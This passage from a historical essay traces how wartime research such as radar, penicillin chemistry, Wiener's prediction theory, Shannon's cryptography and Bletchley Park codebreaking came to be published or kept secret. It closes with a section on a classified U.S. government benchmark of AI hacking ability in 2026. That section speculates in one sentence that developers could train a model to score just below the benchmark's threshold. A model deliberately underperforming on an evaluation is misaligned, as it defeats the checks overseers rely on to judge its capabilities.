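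DuBridge wrote that research in the strict sense was a small but vital part of the work. Most of the effort went into designing parts, building and testing complete sets, helping manufacturers, and teaching the armed forces to use the equipment. Much of what the staff knew was therefore engineering practice, the kind of knowledge Smyth had to leave out of his report on the bomb.

### Rabi's proposal

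Isidor Rabi, a physicist and associate director of the laboratory, proposed the series in the autumn of 1944, when the war in Europe seemed nearly over. According to the online encyclopedia article *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series*, which draws on Robert Buderi's history of radar, Rabi thought that five years of intensive work had advanced subjects such as antenna design and crystal theory by about twenty years. The laboratory would soon close and its staff would scatter, so if nobody wrote the work down, only Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm and a major radar developer, would still have the knowledge.

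The first outlines covered only the basic theory and techniques of microwaves. Some of the staff objected to writing books while soldiers were dying, and they confronted Rabi during the German offensive of December 1944. He went to Los Alamos for a time to escape the criticism. Ridenour says only that planning stopped when the winter's fighting showed that the war was not over. Both accounts can be true, and Ridenour may have seen no reason to record the argument in an official volume.

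Ridenour became editor-in-chief in May 1945 and work began around 1 June. Progress was slow at first because most of the staff cared more about finishing their radar sets than writing about old ones. Their reluctance disappeared after Japan surrendered. About 250 members of the laboratory stayed on to write and edit, and the plan grew to include books on complete radar systems, Loran and mechanical computers.

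### Keeping the authors together

The laboratory was due to close on 31 December 1945. By then the editors had nearly finished the outlines and the authors had made a good start on the writing, but 27 technical books were still unfinished. OSRD set aside $500,000 so that Ridenour's Office of Publications could continue on its own for the first six months of 1946. This was less than half a percent of what the government had spent on the laboratory's contract.

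The money paid for production staff and supplies as well as authors. Ridenour's staff estimated that they would need about 75 typists and 100 draftsmen at the busiest point, and a ton and a half of copy paper. These estimates proved surprisingly accurate. The staff also wrote their own style manual, because hundreds of contributors were using different symbols and abbreviations and no suitable manual existed for technical books.

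To stay, many of the authors had to postpone or turn down fellowships, professorships and jobs in industry. Some work was still unfinished when the office closed. According to its preface, Greenwood, Holdam and MacRae's *Electronic Instruments* (1948) still needed some of its writing, much of its editing and all of its proofreading at that point, and a private company, the General Precision Laboratory, let one of the editors spend much of his time on the book for many months. Other authors corrected proofs without pay long after they had left MIT.

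The last technical volume came out on 22 March 1951, almost five years after the writing staff was supposed to finish. The half-year of funding still mattered a great deal, because the authors did most of the writing while they were in one building with their reports, colleagues and a typing pool. At Los Alamos, by contrast, Eric Jette was writing his plutonium chapter alongside other duties and never finished it.

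### The contract with McGraw-Hill

Ridenour found the publishing arrangements far more troublesome than the outlines, mainly because nobody had done anything like this before. The laboratory had worked under a federal contract, so the Government Printing Office had to approve any publishing plan. It decided that a commercial publisher would be quickest. Carroll Wilson, then Bush's assistant and later general manager of the AEC, helped with these discussions. Three publishers made offers, and McGraw-Hill's was the most favourable to the government.

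The publisher needed an author to sign the contract. MIT was the obvious choice because it had run the laboratory, but signing would make it responsible for manuscripts by hundreds of people who were about to move away. MIT could rely only on their good faith to deliver. According to Ridenour, the negotiations nearly collapsed over this. James Killian, MIT's vice-president, and Curtis Benjamin of McGraw-Hill rescued the talks, and the parties signed on 14 November 1945.

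McGraw-Hill paid for typesetting, printing and binding. Because the government had already paid for the manuscripts, the royalties authors would usually receive went to the United States Treasury. Physics Today's *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951) put these royalties at over $80,000, on sales of more than 150,000 copies. That is about 53 cents a copy, for books that mostly cost $5 to $8.

By January 1953 the Treasury had received $132,367 in royalties, about a quarter of the $500,000 direct cost of preparing the manuscripts and illustrations. Ridenour thought that royalties might eventually repay the whole cost, but this was optimistic. At the pace of the previous two years, the rest would have taken until the mid-1960s, even if sales had not slowed as the books aged.

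McGraw-Hill also estimated that the arrangement saved the government about $260,000 compared with issuing the same material as official reports. The publisher had reason to favor a high figure, but the saving is plausible because the company paid the printing costs.

The contract limited McGraw-Hill's copyright on each volume to ten years from publication, after which anyone could reprint it. An American copyright then normally lasted 28 years, and the owner could renew it for another 28. OSRD's general policy was to give a publisher only as much time as it reasonably needed to sell a first edition. Buyers would not have guessed the ten-year limit from the copyright page, which carried the standard warning that all rights were reserved.

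The arrangement gave McGraw-Hill a reason to print long, specialised books and market them properly, but let it control them only for a short time. Smyth's report was less restricted, since anyone could reproduce it from the first day, but it was also short, already written, and in great demand.

### Security review by outline

The government had declassified much radar technology by the end of 1945, but every volume still needed formal security clearance. Ridenour's office obtained it in two steps from a committee of Army, Navy and Army Air Forces officers.

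The committee first discussed the outlines with the editors. When the officers doubted whether they could release a topic, they either confirmed that the planned passage would contain only unclassified material or cut the topic. The authors then wrote to the approved outline, and the same committee read each finished manuscript to check that the author had followed those decisions.

Under this system, an author who planned a section on a circuit that the Navy still considered secret would learn of the problem before writing it, and could drop the section or confine it to the general principle. Smyth, by contrast, had to cut a finished draft, and reviewers of atomic research usually saw only finished documents. Clearing the outline also saved the officers from arguing about each sentence, because they had already settled which subjects were open. Having the same people do both checks made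 it less likely that a new reviewer would reverse an earlier decision.

Ridenour reported that the committee caused minimal difficulty. He had reason to be polite, since he was thanking its members in print, but McGraw-Hill had issued about twenty of the volumes by the end of 1948, which supports his account.

This method made it harder for historians to learn what was cut. Smyth's drafts and letters show what Groves removed from Smyth's report, but a topic that the radar committee struck from an outline may never have been drafted, and Ridenour did not list the deletions. Readers therefore know that officers cut some topics for security, but not which topics or how many.

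### Patent review

A different group checked that the manuscripts would not weaken the government's patents. Captain R. A. Lavender, OSRD's principal patent adviser, helped set up the review, and John Batchelor read most of the manuscripts.

American law at the time generally gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. If a book from the government's own laboratory credited the wrong person or gave the wrong year for an invention, a rival could use it as evidence against the government's claim to the patent.

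An engineer can build an amplifier without knowing who invented it, so authors could satisfy the patent reviewers without making a technical chapter less useful. In his foreword, which McGraw-Hill printed in the technical volumes, DuBridge explained why they said little about credit. So many people in different laboratories had worked so closely together, he wrote, that it was impossible to know who had contributed to a particular idea. Greenwood and his co-editors were more apologetic, regretting that the rush to finish had often left too little time for the historical study needed to assign credit properly.

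### What the volumes taught

The series covered radar from complete systems down to single parts, and it described work from well beyond MIT. Bell Laboratories let its engineers correct manuscripts before publication, even though Rabi had wanted the series partly to keep Bell from being the only place with this knowledge. A British scientist, B. V. Bowden, joined the editorial staff to obtain British documents and make sure the authors did not overlook British work.

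The chapter lists in *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (Knight, 2013) show how practical the books were. The volume on magnetrons, the tubes that had made microwave radar possible, runs to about 800 pages and has chapters on cathodes, magnets, construction and typical models. The volume on crystal rectifiers, small semiconductor devices that helped receivers detect microwaves, has a chapter on manufacturing them. Smyth had explained the principle of gaseous diffusion but withheld details of the barrier that made it work, whereas the magnetron volume explains both the principle of the device and how to build it.

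*Theory of Servomechanisms*, edited by James, Nichols and Phillips (1947), deals with machines that correct their own errors. A gun-laying radar such as the laboratory's SCR-584 has to keep its antenna pointed at a moving aircraft. The radar measures the angle between the antenna's direction and the direction to the target, and an amplifier drives a motor that turns the antenna to reduce this error. As the antenna moves, the error changes, which changes the signal to the motor, forming a feedback loop.

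In the simplest case, the loop's gain G is the ratio of the antenna's angle to the error that drives it. If the target is at angle θ, the antenna settles at θG/(1 + G), leaving an error of θ/(1 + G). The error is a tenth of the target's angle with a gain of 9, and a hundredth with a gain of 99.

A designer cannot keep raising the gain, because motors and gears take time to respond. If the target swings back and forth fast enough, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the antenna the wrong way. When the gain at that frequency is 1 or more, each swing is at least as large as the last and the antenna never settles. Designers therefore want a high gain for slow movements and a low gain for fast ones. Radar signals also fluctuate at random, and an antenna that responds too readily will follow the fluctuations. The book uses the SCR-584 as an example and covers methods of filtering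 noisy signals.

All of this mathematics also applies to autopilots and the control of chemical plants, so engineers in those fields could use the book even if they had no interest in radar.

*Threshold Signals* (Lawson and Uhlenbeck, 1950) deals with how weak an echo can be before a radar operator misses it. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the same aircraft at twice the distance returns an echo one sixteenth as strong. Eventually the echo disappears in the receiver's own noise, some of which comes from the random motion of electrons. The power of this thermal noise is kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the receiver lets through.

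A pulse lasting a millionth of a second needs a bandwidth of about a million cycles per second. At room temperature, the thermal noise in that band is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Narrowing the band reduces the noise but also blurs and weakens the pulse, so the best bandwidth depends on the length of the pulse. The book compares theory with measurements on this point. The laboratory had built an artificial system for such experiments. Researchers could also use it to test how detection depended on the brightness of the trace, how long the signal lasted, and how many places on the screen the operator had to watch.

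The book also includes a theory of the "ideal observer", begun by the physicist A. J. F. Siegert. This observer makes the best possible use of the received signal to decide whether it contains an echo or only noise. No real operator can do better, so engineers can use the theory to judge how much improvement is still possible.

Other chapters cover unwanted echoes from objects such as the ground or the sea. One remedy is to subtract the echoes of one pulse from those of the next, which removes most of the echo from a hillside because it stays nearly the same, while an aircraft's echo changes. Another chapter covers interference from other transmitters, including continuous waves that vary with random noise. An enemy can jam radar with such waves, so readers could learn a good deal about the effects of jamming even though the book presented the subject as interference.

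### Sales and influence

By March 1951 the series had more than 16,000 pages, an average of about 600 for each technical volume. The sales figure of 150,000 counts single volumes, so about 5,600 copies of each were sold, a large number for a technical work on waveguides or pulse generators. Smyth's report sold far more than that, but it was one inexpensive book for a general public that had just learned of the bomb.

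In a June 1948 review published by AIP, *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series*, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories called four of the volumes "mines of information both theoretical and empirical". He found valuable material on klystrons, another kind of microwave tube, that was unavailable anywhere else. But he thought the organisation suffered because many authors had written to a deadline, which they had missed, and he complained of poor continuity with earlier work. In one place the editors had confused the Kipp point, a technical term, with an author named Knipp.

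The strongest evidence of the series' influence comes from control engineering. The historian Chris Bissell called *Theory of Servomechanisms* perhaps the most influential American publication in the field in the 1940s. The historian David Mindell described it as a standard text that introduced a generation of engineers to a new discipline. Bell Laboratories and another MIT laboratory produced similar books, so control engineering would probably have developed without this one, though perhaps with a different emphasis.

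Wartime researchers learned to purify, etch and dope silicon and germanium to make better radar crystals, and these skills later helped the semiconductor industry. The research also contributed, partly through people who had done it, to the first transistor, which Bell Laboratories built in December 1947. *Crystal Rectifiers*, the volume on the radar crystal research, appeared in 1948, so it cannot have helped with the invention, but it could help others catch up.

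In physics, too, the books' influence is hard to separate from that of their authors. Scientists used wartime microwave techniques to study molecules by the frequencies they absorb and to observe radio waves from space. Many veterans of the laboratory had returned to universities and could teach the techniques in person. The series mattered most to people who had never worked on radar and had no veteran as a colleague. Buderi credits it with keeping wartime microwave knowledge from being concentrated in one company, as Rabi had intended. Nobody can say how far the knowledge would have spread through the veterans alone.

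The books stayed in use for decades. Louis Brown, a physicist who wrote a history of radar, recalled that almost every electronics engineer and experimental physicist had some of them on the shelf for more than a generation. In 1965 Dover Publications, a publisher of inexpensive reprints, reissued the servomechanisms volume unchanged and also reprinted Lawson and Uhlenbeck's book. The ten-year copyrights on both had expired by then. In Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022), an engineer recalls his company acquiring a complete set in the late 1980s. He wondered how books full of vacuum tubes could help people who worked with integrated circuits, and was surprised to find them useful in practice.

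Bissell, quoted on a page Kent Lundberg wrote for MIT in 2002, also saw the series as a political statement that the United States would lead the world in science and technology after the war. Ridenour and DuBridge didn't mention this motive, and both stressed how much the laboratory owed to Britain. But the government did send the books abroad. OSRD bought about 400 copies of each volume, and 125 of those went to the Library of Congress for exchange with other countries.

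### What the series left out

Security explains only some of the gaps. DuBridge wrote that work on components filled most of the volumes, and that the authors still had to omit much of it for lack of space. Lawson and Uhlenbeck had hoped to give a critical account of everything known about detecting signals in noise. But the literature was too large and they had no convenient access to work in progress elsewhere, so they limited themselves mainly to the Radiation Laboratory's own work. In May 1946 *Nature* announced 29 titles and an index, two more titles than McGraw-Hill eventually published. Ridenour does not explain the difference, which could be due to merged volumes as easily as to secrecy.

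OSRD also produced summary technical reports on the work of the NDRC's divisions, but did not sell them. In February 1953, Bush told readers that the background to radar was in published histories and that the summary reports were available "through official channels to authorized persons." So more than seven years after the war, the open books were still only part of the written record. About 250 of the copies of the books that OSRD bought went to people who also received the laboratory's summary reports.

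The index made it harder to find out who had done what. Henney removed all the authors' names and most names of companies and laboratories, because the indexes of the 27 volumes had treated them inconsistently. Lundberg sympathised but wished he could look up every mention of Harry Nyquist, whose work at Bell Laboratories was fundamental to the theory of feedback.

### Henry Guerlac's history

The laboratory also commissioned a history of itself. Henry Guerlac, a historian of science, joined the staff in 1943 and covered the research, the manufacture of radar and its use in battle. He had a draft by 1947, but the book did not come out until 1987. The American Institute of Physics catalogues the draft as *History of radar in World War II* (1947), together with an abbreviated edition.

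DuBridge wrote in the 1953 index volume that "no mechanism for the publication" of Guerlac's history was available, but did not explain why. After the book's release, the radar engineer Merrill Skolnik wrote in his review, *Detecting Radar's Development*, that some inventors had stopped publication after the war because they feared for their patent rights. For forty years the only copies were loose pages in a few libraries.

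Security may also have played a part. The Institute's catalogue entry for Guerlac's *Radar in World War II* describes the 1987 text as uncut and "now declassified", so at least some of it had been secret. The entry does not give the date of declassification. The abbreviated edition might have omitted the secret passages, but it might equally have been a shorter book for a wider audience.

Patents are the best-documented reason why the technical volumes came out but the history did not. Guerlac had to write about who had invented what and when, and patent reviewers watched for exactly those statements in the technical manuscripts. Technical writers could leave them out, but Guerlac would have had to give up much of his subject to do so.

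Patents are unlikely to explain the whole delay, however. An American patent then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so most of those on wartime inventions had probably expired by about 1970. The laboratory, its publications office and OSRD had closed long before then, and no organisation was responsible for publishing a manuscript of more than a thousand pages. Tomash Publishers and the American Institute of Physics finally published it in two volumes that sold for $110.

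## Why were some wartime fields published sooner and more fully than others?

Radar and the bomb differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show why engineers could publish radar in detail but not the bomb. Four more wartime fields help separate the possible causes: the chemistry of penicillin, Norbert Wiener's mathematics of prediction, Claude Shannon's theory of cryptography, and codebreaking at Bletchley Park in England.

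### The presidential orders

Before the war ended, President Truman set a general policy on releasing secret research. The White House's *Executive Order 9568* of 8 June 1945 allowed the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion to review any classified scientific information that the government had produced or paid for, and to recommend its release. The New York Times (1945) reported two days later that the job had gone to Fred Vinson. A new Publication Board advised him. Its members were the Attorney General and the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor, while the Army, the Navy and OSRD could send only liaison officers.

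The civilian departments could therefore press for release, but they could not overrule the military. Vinson had to discuss each proposal with the agency that had classified the information. If the agency objected, he could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, whose decision was final. The President could also remove a whole subject from Vinson's authority by declaring it a "closed field".

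*Executive Order 9604* (Truman, 1945), issued on 25 August, extended the system to scientific and industrial information taken from the enemy and made its "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" government policy, subject to military security. Three days later, Truman ordered departments to release nothing about American codebreaking, past or present, without his approval in each case.

The Publication Board's work passed to the Commerce Department's Office of Technical Services. In June 1947 the office issued Lowry's *OSRD Reports*, an index of the declassified reports that had OSRD numbers. Libraries had begun to receive such reports in 1946, according to CRL, a consortium of research libraries. These were contractors' original reports to a committee, and a reader had to find the relevant ones and piece together an account of the subject from them.

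### Seventy volumes that stayed secret

OSRD also paid for the Summary Technical Report, an account of its weapons research in about seventy volumes, arranged by NDRC division. A group at Columbia University prepared the volumes for the press under a contract that ran from March 1945 to May 1948, according to the university's *Final report of the Summary Reports Group* (1948). The War and Navy Departments then controlled who could have a copy.

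The National Defense Research Committee issued the first radar volume in 1946. The whole volume was marked Secret because some of its chapters were, so readers without clearance could not obtain even the chapters that had a lower classification or none. In the foreword, Bush and Conant contrasted radar, much of which was already public, with submarine warfare, which was "largely classified" and interested fewer people. The submarine warfare division put almost everything it had to report into its Summary Technical Report, which filled more than twenty volumes.

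According to the same radar volume, security kept the subject of HARP out of the Radiation Laboratory's books. HARP was a coating that absorbed radar waves and could camouflage a target. A resonant absorbing layer must be about a quarter of a wavelength thick so that waves reflected from its front surface cancel those reflected from the metal behind it. For 3-centimetre radar, a layer with the electrical properties of air would have to be 7.5 millimetres thick. But waves are shorter inside a material by a factor of √(εμ), where ε is its dielectric constant and μ its magnetic permeability. If εμ is 100, the layer needs to be only 0.75 millimetres thick.

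Much of the wartime work on proximity fuzes, small radio sets that explode a shell or rocket when it comes near its target, was still secret in 1952. In February of that year, *A Catalog of OSRD Reports* (Weiss and White, 1952) listed the ordnance accessories division's reports that were still classified Secret. They included a 476-page Summary Technical Report volume on the fuzes and a report on a test to familiarise staff at a field station with loading and firing rounds. A rival could probably have learned little from the second report, and it most likely stayed secret because nobody had reviewed it separately from the rest of the fuze work.

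The general release came in 1960. A Secretary of Defense memo of 2 August that year declassified Weiss and White's catalogue. According to the Library of Congress' *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*, the collection was declassified that year and the library acquired 35,000 to 40,000 reports and 70 bound volumes of the Summary Technical Report. Some of the reports have never been catalogued. The library began putting the reports online only in 2023, starting with those on transport and on optics and camouflage (Library of Congress, *Opening Access to the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, 2023).

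### Penicillin chemistry

Penicillin came from mould, and during the war chemists tried to make it artificially in case the mould could not supply enough. In December 1943 OSRD organised the American work under contracts with nine drug and chemical companies and two universities. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) cites an estimate by the chemist John Sheehan, who took part, that at least 1,000 chemists worked on the problem. They exchanged secret progress reports with British laboratories.

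The chemists had to know how the atoms in penicillin were arranged before they could copy it, and they disagreed about the arrangement. In 1945 Dorothy Hodgkin and Barbara Low at Oxford settled the question by studying how penicillin crystals scattered X-rays. They found a β-lactam, a strained ring of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom that most chemists had thought unlikely. Their report was classified, and the full work did not become public until 1949, according to the bibliography entry for *X-ray crystallographic investigation of the structure of penicillin*.

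The main findings came out much sooner. On 13 December 1945 Herbert Morrison, the British minister responsible for research, told the House of Commons that nobody yet had a practical way to synthesise penicillin, and that the British and American workers would soon publish what they knew (Hansard, 1945). The two countries' research bodies published a short joint statement on the chemistry in *Science* and *Nature* before the end of the month. *The Chemical Study of Penicillin* (1947), a brief history by the editors of the planned monograph, followed in *Science*.

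The monograph, *The Chemistry of Penicillin* (1949), had 1,094 pages. The National Academy of Sciences compiled it under an OSRD contract, and according to Swann the government spent $30,000 on preparing it. The joint statement had already disclosed the central facts, so the book took until four years after the war mainly because it had to include so many people's results.

The book was long, but it covered chemistry and left private most of what the companies knew about growing the mould in large tanks. Manufacturers relied on those tanks because wartime chemists had produced only traces of synthetic penicillin. Sheehan's team achieved the first full synthesis in 1957. According to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, an international agreement divided the patent rights among the firms, and scientists who wanted to spread penicillin production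 around the world did not know how strictly the firms would enforce those rights.

### Wiener's prediction theory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a report for the NDRC in February 1942 on how to predict a signal and separate it from noise. The practical problem was anti-aircraft fire. A shell might take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim where the bomber would be by then, using a track with measurement errors.

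Wiener treated the track as a random process whose statistical properties are known. If y(t) is the observed track, the predictor estimates the true position a time α ahead by a weighted sum of past observations:

x̂(t + α) = ∫₀^∞ h(τ) y(t − τ) dτ

The weight h(τ) determines how much an observation from τ seconds ago counts. Wiener showed how to find the weights that minimize the average squared error. The solution is simplest when the whole recording is available and the only task is to remove noise unrelated to the signal. The best filter then multiplies each frequency by S/(S + N), where S is the power of the signal at that frequency and N is the power of the noise. It multiplies a frequency by 0.9 if the signal has nine times the power of the noise there, and by 0.5 if they are equal. A gunner cannot use future observations, which makes the mathematics much harder.

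Engineers called the report the "Yellow Peril", after its yellow cover and its difficulty. MIT's Technology Press and the publisher Wiley issued it as a book in 1949. By then much of the theory was in the open literature. The mathematician Norman Levinson had published two simplified accounts in 1947, and the Radiation Laboratory's volume on servomechanisms, also published in 1947, used related methods. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had independently solved a version of the problem for observations made at regular intervals, and published his solution in a Soviet journal in 1941.

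When an engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of the report, Wiener refused and told him to apply to the government. *The Atlantic* printed Wiener's letter of refusal in January 1947. He objected to how the engineer would use the work but did not argue that it should be secret, so his refusal delayed the engineer more than the field.

### Shannon's theory of secrecy

Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories completed *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* on 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender. The report was classified Confidential. He published a revised version, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, in the company's technical journal in October 1949, and noted in a footnote that the original had been declassified.

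Shannon called a system perfectly secret if intercepting a coded message doesn't change the interceptor's estimate of its contents. In symbols, P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every intercepted text E. Any intercepted text must then be a possible encoding of every message. Each key can decode that text into only one message, so the system needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

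Most practical ciphers have fewer keys than this, and Shannon estimated how much coded text an interceptor needs before only one solution makes sense. The length in letters is roughly H/D, where H is the uncertainty about the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty. English has a redundancy of about 3.2 bits per letter, so about 28 letters are enough in principle.

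Anyone could use these results to judge a cipher, but they did not reveal whose ciphers the United States was reading or how. The government kept SIGSALY secret much longer, until 1976. Bell Laboratories had built this wartime system to encrypt telephone calls between Allied leaders, and Shannon had helped to check it.

### Bletchley Park

Staff at Bletchley Park, the wartime centre of British codebreaking, read German military messages encrypted on Enigma machines and built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to attack the more complex cipher they called Tunny. About 9,000 people worked there at the peak. They kept the secret for almost thirty years, until Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974 with the government's reluctant permission. A few accounts had already appeared in Poland and France but attracted little attention in Britain.

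Britain began opening the decrypted messages to the public in 1977 but released the codebreaking methods later. Three codebreakers wrote a long technical report on Tunny in 1945, and the government released it in 2000. Two of Alan Turing's wartime papers on the use of probability in codebreaking came out in 2012.

Officials kept codebreaking secret partly because Britain was still reading other countries' messages, and a government that learns its cipher is broken will change it. In 1945 intelligence chiefs also worried that Germans would claim they had not been fairly beaten if they learned about the codebreaking, so the chiefs told official historians to leave it out.

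Some of the mathematics was harmless enough to publish from another source. Turing's section lined up pairs of naval Enigma messages and counted matching letters to find out whether the messages overlapped in a useful way. If they did, about 1 letter in 17 would match, because German uses some letters more often than others. In an unrelated pair, only 1 in 26 would. Turing scored the evidence in decibans, ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Each match added about 1.8 decibans and each mismatch subtracted about 0.1. A total of 20 meant that the evidence favoured an overlap by a factor of 100.

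Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a very similar test for inspecting munitions. An inspector checks items one at a time, adds up the evidence, and stops as soon as the total is high or low enough to decide about the batch. Wald published his theory in 1945, and Bush and Conant mention a monograph on sampling inspection in their foreword, among the research released for its wide interest. Turing's papers contained much the same idea but stayed secret for another 67 years because they showed how to apply it to ciphers.

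### The six cases side by side

The delays below run from the end of the war in 1945, because secrecy during the fighting was common to all six fields.

| Field | Delay | What came out | What was held back | Who wanted it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 2 to 6 years for the technical books | Theory, design and construction of components and systems | HARP; the Summary Technical Report until about 1960 | The laboratory's leaders and OSRD |
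| Atomic bomb | None for the outline; up to 8 years for basic science | Physics, chemistry and later reactor technology | About half of weapon technology, even in 1993 | Project leaders for the outline; scientists and power companies for more |
| Penicillin chemistry | Months for the main findings; 4 years for the book | Structure, reactions and attempts at synthesis | Firms' knowledge of production | Chemists and the two countries' research bodies |
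| Wiener's prediction theory | 2 years for simplified accounts; 4 for the report | The complete theory | Little of the theory; details of particular weapons | Mathematicians and engineers |
| Shannon's cryptography | 4 years | The general theory | SIGSALY until 1976 | Shannon and his employer |
| Bletchley Park | 29 years for the story; 55 or more for some methods | Histories, then decrypts, then technical reports | Almost everything until the 1970s | Former staff and historians |

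**Civilian demand** clearly affected which atomic secrets were released, since the AEC released reactor technology for the power industry but kept weapon designs secret. It also gave radar and penicillin influential supporters. But demand does not predict well when a field was published. Shannon's paper on the theory of ciphers came out in 1949, the same year as the penicillin book, though few people outside governments had much use for it then.

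Political pressure could lead to disclosures even about codebreaking. When Congress investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor in late 1945, Truman relaxed his secrecy order, and the public learned that the United States had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack. Britain faced no comparable inquiry and kept its success against German codes secret until the 1970s. The American disclosure was still narrow, because the investigators needed the messages but not the methods used to decode them.

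**The number of people who knew** explains very little. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and kept its secret for decades, whereas relatively few had read Wiener's report. The number of firms involved might matter more, because companies that learn a technique want to sell products based on it. The NDRC's radar division had 137 contracts with 18 research institutions and 39 companies. However, Bell, Bendix, Emerson and General Electric all worked on proximity fuzes, and reports by such firms were still classified Secret in 1952.

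The effect of **what the enemy already knew** is harder to test because the enemy changed. Germany had captured a British magnetron in early 1943, but by 1947 American officials were worried about the Soviet Union. In several cases the Soviet government knew a secret and publication still did not follow. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy, had passed the Soviets decrypted messages from Bletchley Park during the war. American officials kept the idea of implosion classified for two years after the first Soviet test. Kolmogorov's paper was in print before Wiener started writing his report, which still took seven years to appear as a book.

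What rivals already knew does not explain in general why some fields were published sooner, because officials could act on a rival's knowledge only if they were aware of it. By later Russian accounts, the engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov proved in a secret 1941 report that a cipher with a random key used only once cannot be broken, which is part of what Shannon proved. Because that report was secret, nobody in Washington could have used it as a reason to release Shannon's paper. Where officials did know what a rival had learned, publishing the same information could confirm to the rival that it was correct. Still, "competent scientists generally know it already" was a sensible condition in Smyth's rules and helped with individual facts.

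One possible explanation is **whether the method was still in use against a rival**. This fits Bletchley Park, the atomic weapons, HARP and the fuzes, but not radar, which the armed forces went on using every day while McGraw-Hill sold books about it. The explanation fits better if it is limited to methods that stop working once the other side understands them. A broken cipher is the extreme case. Proximity fuzes were also vulnerable, since a suitable radio signal could set them off early, and Weiss and White's list includes a 1944 study of how sensitive two types were to countermeasures. Reading how a magnetron works does not make a pilot's aircraft any harder to detect by radar, although he could learn something about jamming.

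Bomb designs stayed secret for a different reason: a rival could copy them. The Soviet Union could also copy American radar, and its engineers could buy the books, but officials evidently thought this mattered less than the benefit at home. The decision to publish therefore depends on both the risk of copying and how much damage officials think a copy would do.

A related distinction is between general research and the details of a particular device. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that secrecy was most worthwhile for work close to design and production, and that limiting the amount and duration of classification could reduce secret technical information by perhaps 90 percent. Shannon's theory, SIGSALY, Wald's test and Turing's papers all fit this pattern. Radar again fits less well, because the books on it included a good deal about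 design and manufacturing.

**Payment for writing up the work** made publication fuller but did not determine whether it happened. The $500,000 that OSRD gave the radar authors and the $30,000 for the penicillin book turned scattered reports into works that others could use. Wiener and Shannon did not need grants because each had already written a nearly complete text. But the government also paid for the Summary Technical Report and the report on Tunny, then kept both secret. Henry Guerlac's history of radar also went unpublished until 1987, although in the 1946 radar volume Alfred Loomis, the head of the NDRC's radar division, still expected the Boston publisher Little, Brown to bring it out with OSRD's other histories.

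The most plausible explanation combines two of the causes. Officials decided what to release mostly by considering whether publication would ruin a method or help a rival build a dangerous weapon. Once they agreed to release something, how much readers could learn depended mostly on whether there was a finished manuscript or money to produce one. Demand influenced both steps by giving officials a reason to approve the release and publishers a reason to print.

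Six cases chosen for their fame cannot establish why some fields were published sooner and more fully. They exclude any field that is still secret, so release looks more common than it was. The cases are also connected, since OSRD paid for several, MIT and Bell Laboratories appear repeatedly, and three of the main publications date from the same year. Knowing that a method stayed secret makes it easy to conclude that it was "still in use". The OSRD reports would allow a fairer test. Weiss and White listed only one division's Secret reports, but a companion catalogue covered the unclassified and Confidential ones. A historian could take a random sample from both catalogues, judge the contents without seeing the classification markings, and check which explanation best predicts what was still Secret in 1952.

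## What research on AI safety is being withheld now?

By December 2026 the United States government had classified a test of how well AI systems can hack computers, but there was no public sign that it had classified research on making them behave as intended. According to press reports, officials were also holding back other test results without classifying them. AI companies kept some of their own findings confidential.

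The consequences of disclosure depend on how the research is withheld. Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison. An official who publishes an unclassified report against instructions may be fired, and a company may sue an employee who reveals its secrets.

### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump ordered the test on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process". They included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications. A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. This one is meant to measure advanced cyber capabilities, which include finding and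 exploiting flaws in software.

The agencies also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it. Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Testing models for dangerous abilities is part of AI safety research, so the order is the clearest known case of the government classifying such work. The order establishes that the process is secret, but the tasks, the threshold and the results are unknown. Trump gave no reason for the secrecy. One plausible reason is that developers who knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold. Another is that tasks built on real, unpatched software flaws would help attackers.

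In the same order, Trump asked for a voluntary framework to go with the test. Under it, developers could ask the government whether a new model was covered, let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models around 1 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which cited three people familiar with the discussions. Staff went through the document with invited companies on 4 August. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration that month to ask how it limited access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework was still unpublished in September,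 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's explanation of the suit, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

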